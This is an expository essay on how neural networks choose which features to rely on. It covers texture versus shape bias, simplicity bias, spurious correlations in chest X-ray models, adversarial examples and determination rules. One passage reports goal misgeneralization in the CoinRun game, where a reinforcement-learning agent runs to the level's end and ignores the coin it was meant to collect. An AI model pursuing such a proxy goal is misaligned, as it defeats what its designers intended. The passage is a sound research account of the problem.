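The four views lead to different expectations. If a general preference for simplicity is enough, the network should rely on the simpler feature, which should usually be the one people meant. If earlier learning is enough, a network first trained on broad data should find the intended feature where a network trained only on the task does not. On the causal view, a change of setting that separates the incidental feature from the label should help, even if it adds few examples. If the intended feature depends on people's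 purposes, no bias can be right every time, because two people can give the same labels to the same examples and mean different features.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories, using only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons.

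The usual score for such a test is the *shape bias*:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of responses that match the shape, and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. For the cat with an elephant's skin, "cat" adds one to $n_s$, "elephant" adds one to $n_t$, and "clock" doesn't count. People scored 95.9%. The four networks, trained on ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories), scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, a standard network that most later studies also use, scored 22.1%.

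Texture is a good guide to ImageNet's labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. Its top five predictions still included the right category for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. Training on these photographs therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn shape if texture is easier to learn.

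The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer matched the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The network was already capable of learning shape, but it did so only after the researchers decided that texture should not count and scrambled it. Altering the data in this way is a form of prior specification, much like distorting the colours of photographs to make a model ignore colour.

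### Doubts about the test

For several years most researchers accepted that networks of this type, called convolutional networks, rely on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three problems with the evidence. The repainting carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a response that matched the "texture" could have been a response to a shape. It also covered the whole picture with texture, while the shape took up only part of it. And the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

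Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Using nine pieces destroys the overall arrangement but leaves parts such as a wheel recognisable, while using 36 destroys the parts too. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that keeps edges. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of names rather than icons. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

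| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. This seems to rule out that it depends mainly on texture, but the two treatments were not equally severe. By the researchers' measures, a filter of this kind removes about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces removes more than 80% of the shape. People kept 76%, and the comparison with them doesn't have this problem because they saw the same pictures as the networks.

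The last two rows matter more for choosing between the views. With better training, the same ResNet-50 design came much closer to people, and CLIP almost matched them. We would expect this if broad earlier learning leads a network towards the features people use, although CLIP's design also differs from ResNet-50's. A network of CLIP's type trained without text kept 64% when local shape was disrupted, so text may account for some of the improvement.

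Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on medical and aerial images. The medical networks depended more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture. Both seem reasonable, since doctors use colour to judge a patch of skin, and a ploughed field seen from above is mostly texture. These results make it hard to argue that networks in general should rely on shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people could recognise the cues in the old images. The study asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. Convolutional networks had even more trouble. When they could choose from all their categories, they named the shape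 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted in 2018 that many of the images seemed hard to recognise.

The shape bias hides this problem because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, and so does one that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A network can also raise its score just by getting worse at textures.

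Kim and colleagues therefore made 6,000 new images with each cue in a purer form. Ten of the categories are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as brain coral. Agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, and the convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The researchers also scored shape and texture separately, by how high the network ranked the right category. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 with the old images, but 0.49, or no preference, with the new ones. The new test is better at showing which cues a network can use, but less informative about which cue it would favour for something like a cat, which people can recognise by either.

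Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested shape recognition without weakening texture. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets a point only if it recognises both pictures. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. Two networks with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 75%, scored 23.6% and 77.8%. The network that scored 77.8% had been trained on pictures with text, and the other on category labels alone. Training on repainted photographs greatly raised the older shape-bias score but hardly changed this one.

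The same was true of adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it. This appeared to make networks rely more on shape when they were tested on the old images, but neither Doshi and colleagues' test nor Kim and colleagues' showed this effect. Because these two tests are quite different but gave the same result, the old test was probably wrong.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.34 to 0.90 without repainting any photographs. They began training with pictures that were blurred, low in contrast and faintly coloured, as a newborn would see them, and gradually made them clearer and more colourful. The shape-bias figure comes from the old images, so it is weak evidence by itself. But a network trained this way also recognised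 36% of abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes, compared with 9% for a standard one. Poor eyesight might therefore help infants by hiding fine texture, without anyone telling them that texture is unimportant. However, the researchers did give the network some direction, because they tried many versions of the training and chose this one for its high shape bias.

### Digits above vehicles

Photographs contain too many features to list, so some researchers build data from a few known parts. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked two small pictures in each image. One class had a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other had a handwritten 1 above a truck. The digit and the vehicle each matched the label perfectly, just as colour and shape do for the red cubes and blue balls.

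The researchers trained four kinds of network on 50,000 of these images, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. They then shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their accuracy or confidence. One of the networks reached 95.4% when it had only the vehicles to go by, so the vehicles were not too difficult to learn.

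Another experiment used lists of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for members and negative for non-members, but in a tenth of cases it was close to zero and uninformative. Going by its sign would therefore give the right answer 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the label perfectly, but members and non-members alternated in seven bands along its scale, so a rule needed six cut-off points to separate them. The networks used only the simpler first number and were right about 95% of the time. Without it, they reached 100% using the other 49.

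This result counts against the view that simplicity is enough, because the simple feature was worse even at predicting the labels. With more data, a complicated rule might have replaced it. A learner that uses the simple feature well wastes about 0.1 bits per label, compared with 1 bit for guessing. By Marty and colleagues' formula, a complicated rule therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples to replace the simple feature as to beat guessing.

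In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returned to the digits and vehicles with a simple four-layer network. Ordinary training still produced a network that used only the digit. When Yunis replaced the digit in the test images with the other class's digit, the network got nearly all of them wrong, but when he replaced the vehicle instead, its answers stayed the same. Muon, a newer training method designed to make better use of weaker signals, did not help.

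Yunis then looked for the input patterns that each layer responded to most strongly. In the first layer, the top two were clearly digit detectors. He blocked the top three patterns in every layer, trained a new network from scratch, blocked its top patterns as well, and repeated the process. After enough rounds, the networks began to use the vehicles, and swapping the vehicles then caused errors on more than 60% of images. The procedure did not work on larger networks, and the later networks were also less accurate overall.

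The method can uncover a feature that ordinary training misses, as it did here with vehicles, without anyone specifying it in advance. But it steers later networks away from whatever the first one learned. If the digit was the essential feature, the first network was the right one and the later rounds made things worse. Someone who knows which feature matters still has to choose between the networks.

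### Predictive features and available ones

Shah and colleagues defined simplicity by the number of cut-off points a rule needs, which works for bands of numbers but not for photographs. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish more broadly between a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

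In their artificial data, each example has a "core" feature $z_c$ and a "shortcut" feature $z_s$. Both are numbers, and the sign of each is a guide to the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The predictivity of feature $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \Pr\left(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\right).$$

To make a feature more available, the researchers multiplied it by a larger number before mixing the two features into the input. The best possible classifier would also make some use of the shortcut, so they measured only the excess:

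$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{best classifier}}.$$

Reliance is $+1$ for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature.

When the core feature and the shortcut each predicted correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks relied on it too much even if it predicted correctly only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear ones.

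The linear learner relied on colour because of its larger scale, but many sets of weights fit equally well, since colour was an exact copy of shape. When the features are noisy, only one set of weights fits best, and a linear network can find it whatever the features' scales.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for wide networks with one hidden layer and a common nonlinear step called ReLU. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, where $a_i$ is the feature's strength and $\mu_i$ measures how far it separates the two classes. For a feature that is right 90% of the time, $\mu_i$ is about 1.28, and for one that is right 85% of the time, it is about 1.04. The less accurate feature therefore needs to be only 24% stronger for the network to be more sensitive to it. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference in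 sensitivity appears only in a ninth derivative, so the condition predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

In pictures, size can make a feature available. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each object indicated the label. A standard network relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably than the smaller object's.

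This helps explain the cow and camel case, since grass usually fills more of the picture than the cow does. According to Yunis, the classic demonstration is Sara Beery and colleagues' 2018 work with ordinary photographs.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect with pictures of birds against various backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive of the label, the network's accuracy fell sharply for birds in front of the "wrong" background, much more than the best possible classifier's would have. Accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. The bird predicted the label better than the background did, so the network was not just choosing between equally predictive features.

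### Parity and the effect of more data

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested whether newer architectures or larger data sets would solve the problem, using features whose predictivity and availability he could set exactly. Each feature is a string of 0s and 1s in which about half the digits matter, and the learner does not know which half. The feature's value depends on whether the number of 1s among the relevant digits is odd or even. If the first and third digits of a four-digit string matter, 1011 has two relevant 1s, so its value is "even". Changing either relevant digit would make it "odd", so no digit is informative by itself. Longer strings make the feature less available. There are 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 digits and 705,432 ways to choose half of 22.

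Paren compared simple layered networks with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. From 8,000 examples, both reliably learned a feature of 16 digits. With 80,000 examples, the simple network learned one of 22 digits, but the transformer could no longer learn even 18 in the same number of training steps. It was right on only 50.6% of its training examples, about what guessing gives. With ten times as many steps it reached 100%, so the more varied data had slowed its learning but not prevented it.

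Transformers handled wrong labels better than the simple networks, which tended to memorise them, but had more difficulty with long strings. The better architecture for finding the more predictive feature therefore depended on whether the obstacle was noise or complexity.

When there were just two features, one had eight digits and was right 85% of the time, while the other varied in length and reliability. Given at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case, though the transformer also got more training steps as its data grew.

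Paren then gave the networks five weak features, each right 60% of the time, and one strong feature that was always right. If the weak features make independent errors, a majority vote of the five is right only about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted their training data almost perfectly, so they must have memorised many of the examples. Yet they generally failed to use the strong feature once it had ten or more digits. Unlimited fresh examples helped the simple networks, but the transformers often did worse.

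The comparison between architectures needs some caution, because the transformers had about 35 times as many adjustable weights and different training settings. This doesn't affect the more general finding that a network can fail to use a perfectly predictive feature present in every example, and that extra data may or may not change this.

### Two goals that coincide in training

The same problem arises when a system learns from rewards instead of labels. *CoinRun* is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally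 ignored it and ran to the end. It was still good at avoiding obstacles, so it had learned the skills needed for the intended goal but used them for a different one.

More varied training levels reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coins placed at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level. The agent then found coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one. This is probably the clearest support for the causal view among these experiments, because the agent did not need examples of every position, only some levels where the coin was not at the end. But the experimenters knew that they had to move the coin. If they had varied the colour of the walls instead, the two goals would still have coincided.

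Success rates can overstate how much an agent relies on the intended feature. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs to the right will pick up many coins because they are in its way. The trained agent may have got more coins only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

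The same work describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without rewards and did turn back for the coin. An agent can learn from levels without rewards that the coin and the wall are separate things, but not which of them the earlier rewards were for. That choice must have come from the design of the learning method.

### Who decides which feature is essential

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use partly artificial data for such tests because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. When researchers build each example from known parts, they can easily change one part and see whether the network's answers change. This can give strong evidence about which part the network uses.

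Correlations in the training data are much weaker evidence of what a network relies on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is more common in contradictions, but a network trained on such sentences may or may not use it. They had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a suspect cue while preserving the meaning, then measured how much the network's prediction changed. Of ten suspect cues, an older language network called BERT relied on nine, and a similar one called RoBERTa relied on six. In a separate test on the sentiment of reviews, the researchers found no cue that the networks relied on. BERT and RoBERTa learned the sentence task from the same labelled examples, so the difference between them most likely came from their earlier training on unlabelled text.

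Experiments of either kind can show that a network uses a feature, but the experimenter has to judge whether it *should*. Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer, and shape became the standard because most people chose it. Hermann and colleagues called one feature "core" because they had made it more predictive or less available than the other. In the *CoinRun* test, the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, but the training rewards would have been the same if they had wanted it to run to the right.

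Two people could supply the same 50,000 labelled images and want different things from them. Shah and colleagues' networks would suit someone who needed a program to read digits, whatever was printed underneath, but would be useless to someone who needed to tell cars from trucks. No bias could satisfy both people, because a network trained in the same way on the same examples cannot do what each of them wants. An experiment can therefore measure, at most, how often a bias happens to match what people want.

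## Whether a feature is incidental in itself or only for a purpose

A defender of the causal view can accept that people may want different things from the same labelled pictures and still hold that grass is incidental to whether an animal is a cow, regardless of anyone's purpose. On the view that whether a feature is incidental depends on the purpose, grass is incidental only because somebody wants to recognise cows wherever they stand.

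Statisticians define a spurious correlation without reference to a purpose. A correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, so that it arises by chance or because a third variable affects both. Machine learning researchers borrowed the word but seldom use it in this sense.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang searched for papers that used the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", and found 713. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 frequently cited works. They read these 65 closely to work out what standards researchers were applying. They then screened the other 513 papers and added 222, for a total of 287.

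Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) used a causal definition. The rest mostly relied on one or more of four other standards.

| Standard | A model should use only features that... | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | still predict the label in new data | 126 |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 |

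The exact counts depend on judgement, because many papers never define the word and Bell and Wang had to infer a standard from the reasons given for concern. The low number of causal definitions is also weak evidence against the causal view, because a researcher who complains that a feature fails in new data may be describing a result of the feature having no causal connection to the label.

Each of the four standards is incomplete without a purpose. Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph of an angler holding up a tench. ImageNet labels it "tench" and has no category for anglers, so only the fish seems relevant, but the photographer was probably more interested in the person. Generalisability also depends on a purpose. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so someone has to decide whether a model should work in another city or on another continent. Human-likeness is incomplete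 too because people differ, as the weaker preference for shape among Tsimane' speakers suggests.

### The marks of a hospital

Bell and Wang illustrate the four standards with a medical case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones.

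A network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. But ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, so much of its apparent skill came from telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training, it scored 0.815.

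To test this explanation, the researchers drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied how common pneumonia was. When the rate was 5% at both, a network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on the two hospitals rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the pattern fits the idea that the network learned to recognise the hospital and so learned less about the disease.

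The case is famous for a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The heatmaps that highlighted the token came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, separate from the one trained to detect pneumonia. The hospital network was right about more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It hardly needed the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Bell and Wang describe the pneumonia network as having learned to detect the token. That network probably relied on some marks of the hospital, but the heatmaps don't show whether the token was one of them.

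Whichever marks they were, one can object to them by all four standards. They have nothing to do with lungs, they don't help in Indiana, no radiologist would diagnose from them, and they could leave a patient untreated. These objections depend on what the network is for. If it will be used only on new patients from the same two hospitals, the marks do generalise. A doctor who knows that pneumonia is common on a patient's ward may reasonably take that into account, so it isn't obvious that the hospital is irrelevant or that a person would ignore it. If an administrator used the network only to forecast how many beds each hospital needed, its reliance on the marks might do no harm.

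The standards can also conflict. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the patient's chest, and the tube can be easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network may therefore learn to detect tubes. Zech and colleagues point out that rules based on common medical practice may generalise well, since doctors elsewhere do the same things. But this rule would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who have just arrived in an emergency department and don't have a tube yet. The rule is therefore acceptable by the standard of generalisability but not by the standard of harmfulness. By the standard of relevance, one could argue either way, because the tube isn't part of the collapse but is strong evidence that a doctor has diagnosed one.

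### Moonlight, tides and true stereotypes

The statisticians' definition would avoid these conflicts, but it classes as spurious some features that people have good reason to use. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Floodlighting a beach would not change the tide, so the correlation between brightness and tidal range is spurious by this definition. Yet someone who measured the brightness could predict the tidal range fairly well, next year as well as this year.

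Moonlight therefore helps to predict the tide but not to change it, so its relevance seems to depend on the purpose. Knowing the causes still helps with prediction, because the moon's role explains why the correlation is reliable and when it will fail, such as on a cloudy night or after somebody builds a brightly lit harbour. Someone who had only records from clear nights on a dark beach could not anticipate either failure.

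People may also want a model to ignore a correlation that is true and stable. Much online abuse is aimed at minority groups, so messages that mention these groups are more likely to be abusive. A filter that uses this correlation will block harmless messages, and Bell and Wang cite a study in which such filters often rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. A causal test supports ignoring the correlation, because adding the word "lesbian" to a friendly message does not make it abusive.

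Knowing the cause of a pattern is less help in deciding what an image generator should draw. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large American companies are men, so a program that draws them that way is accurate. Some users want pictures of the world as it is, while others want pictures of a world in which jobs depend less on gender. Finding out why most nurses are women would not settle that disagreement.

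### Patterns that people cannot see

The standard of human-likeness is hardest to apply when a network relies on something no person can perceive. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a network gives a different answer. In the best-known case, researchers made an invisible change to a picture of a panda, and a network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought that such errors came from random noise that networks had picked up in training.

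Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks were using real regularities. They define a feature $f$ as any function that gives each picture $x$ a number, scaled so that its average is zero. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the feature is *useful* when

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

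which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* when it remains useful after an opponent has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but *non-robust* feature predicts the labels of ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can reverse it.

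To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers assigned each picture in a training set a random category. If a picture of a dog was assigned "cat", they altered it invisibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It classified 63.3% of the photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it classified 87.9% correctly.

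A harder version of the experiment relabelled each category as one particular other category, so that, for instance, all the dogs were labelled "cat" and all the cats "frog". A network that relied on visible features would call every real dog a cat. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet. The visible features pointed to the wrong answers, so the useful knowledge must have been in the invisible changes. This holds even though, as critics objected, some knowledge leaked into the new training set from the network used to make the changes, which had learned from correct labels.

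Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. In their view, adversarial examples look like mistakes only by a human standard of similarity, and anyone who wants networks to meet that standard has to build it into the training. This strongly supports the view that a feature is incidental only for a purpose. However, the test photographs came from the same collections as the originals, so the experiment does not show that the patterns would remain predictive with a different camera or a different way of storing the images.

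### Real features or artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects these results with Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Quine's appeal to evolution does not show that properties that human senses miss are unsuitable for prediction. Networks might therefore give science a different starting point from the one evolution gave people.

But Buckner thinks that before scientists rely on the invisible patterns, they should consider whether the patterns are *artefacts*, a third possibility besides noise and real features. An artefact is a pattern that arises from the way an instrument processes its input. Lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, but it was not part of the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the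 field of vision. He had auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner does not claim that the patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues are artefacts. Differences that most people cannot see can still be real. Some birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that most people miss. What counts as an artefact can also depend on purpose. Photographers usually try to avoid lens flare, but J. J. Abrams wanted it in his first *Star Trek* film.

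One test Buckner suggests is whether changing a feature would change what it indicates. Treating his migraine would not have changed the forest, which suggests that the aura was an artefact. Networks that predict how proteins fold may use complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule, and if scientists could use such a pattern to produce a particular fold, the pattern would probably be real. Buckner admits that the test may be too strict. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, and erasing it from the image would not cure the patient. If features had to be causes of what they indicate, a radiologist would have to ignore the cloudy patch as well as the token.

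Another test is whether the same features are useful to networks trained by different methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks by four methods on sets of pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features. Three of the methods learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches, and for these, labels were used only to fit a simple classifier on top of the trained network. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

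Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular training method, as flare is tied to a lens. That seems the best reading of their results, but agreement between methods is an imperfect guide to what is real. A bird's colours that only a fourth type of colour receptor can detect would fail the same test if most of the animals looking at it had three types. Some adversarial examples may also have nothing to do with predictive patterns, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

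The philosopher Florian Boge takes more seriously the possibility that some of the patterns are real. The title of Boge (2024), *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. A network that relies on a shortcut is like Hans. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by using features that hold generally but that people have no concept for.

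One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network that learned to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum. It used three internal numbers to summarise the motion. One matched the damping, another matched the spring constant, and the third hardly varied. Researchers could recognise the first two because physicists already knew what to compare them with. Boge expects that, in a less familiar system, people might see a network succeed and be unable to say what it had learned. This would be a difficulty for the claim that theories and purposes make features relevant, because a feature would have mattered to the phenomenon before it appeared in anyone's theory.

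### Choosing a target and finding what bears on it

Defenders of the causal view have a good answer to most of these cases. Somebody has to choose what the learner should predict or bring about, but the causes then determine which features are relevant to it. A person can use chest tubes to count patients with collapsed lungs but not to find the untreated ones, however much they want to.

This answer works well for a factual concept such as pneumonia. If the target is lung infection, cloudy patches are relevant because infection produces them, whether the patient is in Indiana or New York. The token is incidental because swapping the two hospitals' tokens would not change which patients are infected.

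Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons why pneumonia seemed so much more common at Mount Sinai. Many of its patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labels were more generous, because their program marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report raised pneumonia even as a possibility. The other labels followed a stricter rule, so the same X-ray could have received different labels at the two hospitals. This makes the hospital a cause of the label though not of the infection. A user should therefore keep the marks of the hospital to predict the label but drop them to detect the infection, and the labelled X-rays cannot show which the user wants. Even after the user has decided, Lin and colleagues' theorem means that pooled data alone may not reveal the stable features.

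For a conventional concept like "dax", the target is how people use the word. Causal tests can still show a good deal about which features matter. An experimenter can paint a cube blue, show it to speakers and see whether they still call it a dax. If they do, and they reject a red ball, shape matters to the use of the word and colour doesn't. The experiment tests speakers instead of blocks, but its result is just as factual.

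But what influences how people apply a label may differ from what they think should count. Suppose moderators are quicker to mark a message as abusive if it contains the word "gay". If moderators everywhere share the habit, a method that looks for stable causes of the label will keep the word as a relevant feature. Yet if someone pointed out the pattern, many of the moderators would probably call their own labels mistaken, appealing to what the label is for.

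If speakers have never decided whether "dax" applies to blue cubes, the experimenter has no settled use to discover, but the speakers can settle one by giving the word a purpose. Suppose they agree to use "dax" for blocks that are safe to leave on a high shelf. Blue cubes then count as daxes and colour becomes incidental, although nobody has learned anything new about the blocks.

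## How people can tell a learner what matters, and how much they can say

Once speakers have agreed that a dax is a block that is safe to leave on a high shelf, they can tell a learner so. Most concepts that people want a machine to learn are harder to define, which is why people collect labelled examples. They can still narrow the set of possible concepts without giving a definition, for example by supplying a record of where each photograph came from or a program that distorts the colours. They can also state outright which features matter, and researchers have tried several ways of getting such knowledge into a trained model.

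### Stating what settles a question

In 1987 Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, worked out the logical form of a statement about which features matter. In their example, Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang GLX hatchback with a V6 engine, in good condition. John's car is worth about $3,500, so Bob's probably is too. John's car is also red, but that is no reason to think Bob's is.

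Both inferences start from the same resemblance between the same two cars, so a measure of how alike the cars are cannot explain why only one of them is sensible. Counting cases does not explain it either, because each inference rests on a single case. The explanation is that people already know that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year settle its value, and that they do not settle its colour. Davies and Russell call this a *determination rule*. Features $F$ determine a property $G$ if

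$$\forall x, y:\; F(x) = F(y) \;\Rightarrow\; G(x) = G(y).$$

Here $F(x)$ stands for the six features of car $x$, and $G(x)$ for its value. Bob's car and John's car agree on all six features, so by the rule they have the same value. John's is worth $3,500, so Bob's is too. This argument is deductively valid, so its conclusion is as certain as the rule. If $G$ is colour instead, the rule is false, because Ford painted such cars in several colours.

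The statement "every car of this type is worth $3,500" would also justify the conclusion, but then nobody would need to look at John's car. A determination rule doesn't specify the price, so the learner still has to see one example. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, gives a yes-or-no example in which someone is sure that either every car leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge has to pay a toll or none does, but doesn't know which until they watch one car.

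Davies connects such rules with Mitchell's inductive bias and Goodman's overhypotheses. The belief that each bag holds marbles of a single colour is a determination rule, with the bag as $F$ and the colour as $G$. For the red cubes and blue balls, the rule would be "shape determines stability". With this rule, a learner that has seen a red cube stay put can conclude that a blue cube will too. The person who supplied the rule need not have known whether the cubes or the balls stayed put.

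"Shape and colour determine stability" is also true, because adding features to a true determination rule never makes it false. But including colour doesn't help the learner, because it leaves the same four hypotheses as before. Each unnecessary yes-or-no feature doubles the number of kinds the learner needs to see an example of. If someone leaves out a necessary feature, such as a car's condition, the learner will confidently price a wreck at $3,500. A person who is unsure about a feature should therefore usually include it.

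Even a correct rule may leave a lot to learn. If each of the six features of a car had just five values, there would be $5^6 = 15{,}625$ types, and a learner couldn't use the rule to infer the price of one type from the price of another. A dealer would guess that a car one year newer is worth slightly more, but that guess requires a further bias.

Davies and Russell thought that people often have this kind of knowledge when they have little else. Nobody can work out a country's grammar and vocabulary from other facts about the country, but most people know that nationality determines native language, with a few exceptions. Experts may also find it easier to list the factors in a decision than to give the rules for making it. But a single exception, like those to the nationality rule, makes a strictly logical rule false.

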